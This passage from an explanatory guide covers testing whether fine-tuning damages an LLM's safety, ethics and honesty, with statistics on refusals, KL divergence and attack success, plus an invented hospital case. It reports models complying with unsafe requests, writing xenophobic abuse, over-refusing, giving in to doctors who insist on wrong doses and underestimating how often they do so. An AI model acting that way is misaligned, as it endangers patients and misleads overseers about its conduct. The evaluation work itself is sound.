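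Scoring only answered questions is the better way to measure moral knowledge. If refusals counted as errors, a model that could judge every scenario but had become too cautious to answer would get the same score as one that had lost its moral knowledge, although the two need different repairs. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) calculates accuracy only on scenarios where the model gives a definite answer.

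Under this rule, a model that answers only one question and gets it right scores 100%. A developer should therefore report the share of questions answered alongside the accuracy, and compare the two versions on the questions both answered.

The developer also has to define what counts as a refusal, which the audit doesn't do. The smallest fine-tuned model declined everything with no worked examples and nothing with five. Many of those refusals may have been answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. That probably isn't the full explanation, because the two larger models declined more often with examples.

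Format can also distort safety scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and one version then answered most harmful prompts with a single character. Another model, used as the judge, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity with safety scores, because high perplexity is a sign that the responses may be incoherent.

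The audit's averages have another problem: the 59.14% comes from all five chat models, including some with no counterpart in a given route. Subtracting each chat model's score from its own reasoning version's score gives a different result.

| Route | Reported change in ethics accuracy (points) | Average change within pairs (points) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | −33.4 | −33.8 | 2 |
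| Reinforcement learning | −5.8 | −24.2 | 3 |
| Distillation | −6.6 | −0.9 | 4 |

Reinforcement learning looked slightly better than distillation in the reported averages but did far worse within pairs. A developer comparing one old model with one new one avoids this problem, as long as both answer the same questions.

### KL divergence as a warning sign

Scoring takes judges and right answers, but a developer can measure how far a model has moved without either, using its KL divergence from the old model:

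KL(P ‖ Q) = average of log(P(y) / Q(y)), over responses y written by the new model

P is the new model's probability for a response and Q is the old model's. Suppose each model has only one way to refuse a request and one way to comply. If the old model refused 90% of the time and the new one refuses 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

Kini and colleagues measured it for models with 1.5 billion weights. On the ethics questions, the value was 19 after reinforcement learning, 27 after distillation and 410 after fine-tuning on reasoning. The model with the value of 410 was the one that declined every question. It had also become worse at mathematics, so the high value was a correct warning of general damage rather than of a specific loss of ethics.

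A low divergence is less informative, because the model's honesty may still have clearly changed. On questions about recent events, the divergence was only 8 after reinforcement learning and 12 after distillation, both below the 13 for the ordinary instruction tuning that had produced the chat model. Yet the two reasoning models declined questions about late 2025 only half as often as the chat model (about 14% against 29%).

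The values also grow with response length, because small differences at each token add up. On the toxicity prompts, which asked for about 150 words, every reasoning model scored above 320. Dividing each value by the number of tokens in the response would make prompt sets easier to compare.

Kini and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal, and the measure doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or a loss. The hospital should expect a high value on questions about doses, which the update is meant to change. A high value on requests for help with poisoning would be a reason to read those responses first.

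### How much of a change is chance

A test uses a sample of all the prompts that a model might receive, so its result would vary with a different sample. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error, or typical size of this variation, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 240 harmful prompts and an attack success rate of 10%, it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 240), or about 1.9 percentage points. At 15%, it is about 2.3. If the old and new models had answered separate sets of 240 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

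√(1.9² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.0 points

A rise from 10% to 15% is then about 1.7 standard errors. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The developer would need nearly 700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level.

Giving both models the same prompts usually helps, because the developer can count the responses that changed. The rise from 10% to 15% means successful attacks went from 24 to 36. Perhaps the new model complied with 14 requests that the old one refused, and refused 2 that the old one carried out. If the update had no real effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4 times in 1,000. If 30 responses changed for the worse and 18 for the better, the net rise would be the same, but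 the evidence of a real effect would be much weaker.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A single borderline result is therefore a reason to rerun that test on more prompts.

A model's responses also vary from one run to the next. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) show a fine-tuned model responding to a user who asked for abuse of Asian students. The model rebuked the user in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another. If users will get randomly varied responses, the developer should therefore collect several responses to each prompt.

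Fraser and colleagues also repeated the training five times with the same data and settings but different random seeds, which control chance details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Comparing two retention methods therefore requires several training runs of each, but deciding whether to release one particular model doesn't, because users will only use that one.

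### Four diagnoses

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, the developer can combine the behavioural result with the internal one.

| | Behaviour still present | Behaviour missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Information still readable** | Kept: no repair needed | Unused: retrain briefly on examples of the behaviour |
| **Information no longer readable** | Moved or bypassed: train a new probe and reword the prompts | Probably erased: teach it again, or return to the old weights |

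Content that seems to have been kept still needs a test under pressure.

A small set of examples is often enough for unused content, as it was for refusal in LLaMa-2-7B-Chat. The set should also include cases where the model should not show the behaviour.

If the behaviour remains but the old probe fails, the information may have moved to other activations, where a new probe would find it. If a new probe fails too, the model may be relying on something shallow, such as a stock refusal triggered by certain words. Rewording the prompts would expose this, and the fix would be to train on more varied examples.

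When both are missing, the developer should check whether the content was erased with the kind of recovery test that Zheng and colleagues used for facts. If the content comes back after brief retraining, the probe missed it. Otherwise the model has to learn it again from data like the original training data.

Putting worked examples in the prompt is an easier check, and it works without access to activations. In the audit by Kini and colleagues, two Qwen3 reasoning models scored 37% and 51% on ethics without examples, and 88% and 96% with five. The models had apparently kept much of the ability but needed examples to show it. However, the scores may overstate that ability. In nearly every row, accuracy and the share of wrong acts called acceptable add up to 100%, so the scenarios may all describe wrongdoing. If they do, a model could get full marks by always answering "wrong". Asante and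 colleagues found that examples also partly restored ethics accuracy in models that had lost it through compression.

Repairing a model can cause new losses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished LoRA update to stay closer to the weight changes that made the original model safe. On a Qwen model with 8 billion weights fine-tuned on science questions, even the safest setting lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 67.8% and slightly raised the rate of harmful responses, from 5.7% to 6.6%. A repaired model therefore has to repeat all the tests, including those it passed the first time.

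### An invented update from start to finish

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its assistant on 5,000 questions about new treatment guidelines. The update and all its figures are invented.

Before training, the hospital decides that attack success may rise by at most 3 points and that over-refusal must stay below 10%. The assistant must decline at least 55% of questions that the guidelines don't cover, and may decline at most 12% of questions that they do cover. When a doctor insists on a wrong dose, it may give in at most 8% of the time. The hospital then tests the old and new versions.

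| Measure | Prompts | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on new guidelines | 300 | 41% | 88% |
| Attack success | 240 | 10% | 15% |
| Over-refusal | 250 | 6% | 5% |
| Moral scenarios answered | 300 | 98% | 71% |
| Moral accuracy, answered scenarios | 300 | 84% | 85% |
| Declined, not covered by guidelines | 200 | 62% | 24% |
| Declined, covered by guidelines | 200 | 9% | 4% |
| Gives in to a doctor who insists | 200 | 5% | 20% |
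| Assistant's own estimate of giving in | – | 6% | 6% |

The updated model fails on 14 attacks that the old model refused and refuses 2 that the old model failed on, so the rise in attack success is unlikely to be due to chance. The harmfulness probe from the old model works as well as before, which suggests that the updated model still represents harmfulness but doesn't use it when deciding whether to refuse. The hospital prepares 50 training examples, half refusals and half helpful answers to alarming but innocent questions, such as a parent's question about swallowed tablets.

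The apparent loss of moral knowledge comes from scenarios that the assistant discussed at length without giving a verdict. With two worked examples in the prompt, it answers 97% of them, and its accuracy stays the same. The hospital therefore corrects the test and leaves the model's moral knowledge unchanged.

Honesty about the guidelines' limits has clearly suffered. The old probe still separates covered from uncovered questions, so the assistant seems to still have the information but no longer act on it. The hospital adds "I don't know" answers for questions the new version gets wrong, along with an equal number of correct answers for questions it gets right.

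The assistant's estimate of how often it gives in to doctors was nearly right before the update but is now far too low. Training it to answer 20% would correct the estimate, but patients would remain at risk because the assistant would still give in. The hospital therefore trains it to keep to the correct dose when a doctor objects.

After these repairs, the hospital runs every test on the reserve prompts. The old version's scores on these prompts were close to its earlier scores. For the repaired version, attack success is 10%, over-refusal is 7%, and accuracy on the guidelines is 86%. The assistant gives in 7% of the time and estimates that it does so 6% of the time. It declines 10% of covered questions and 57% of uncovered ones.

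Every result is within the limits, but the 57% rate of declining questions that the assistant should decline has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the true rate could be below 55%. Even at 57%, the assistant answers 43% of those questions. Because the old version still gives the old doses, the hospital releases the repaired assistant to doctors and nurses, who can check its answers against the guidelines, and sends patients' questions about doses to a pharmacist.
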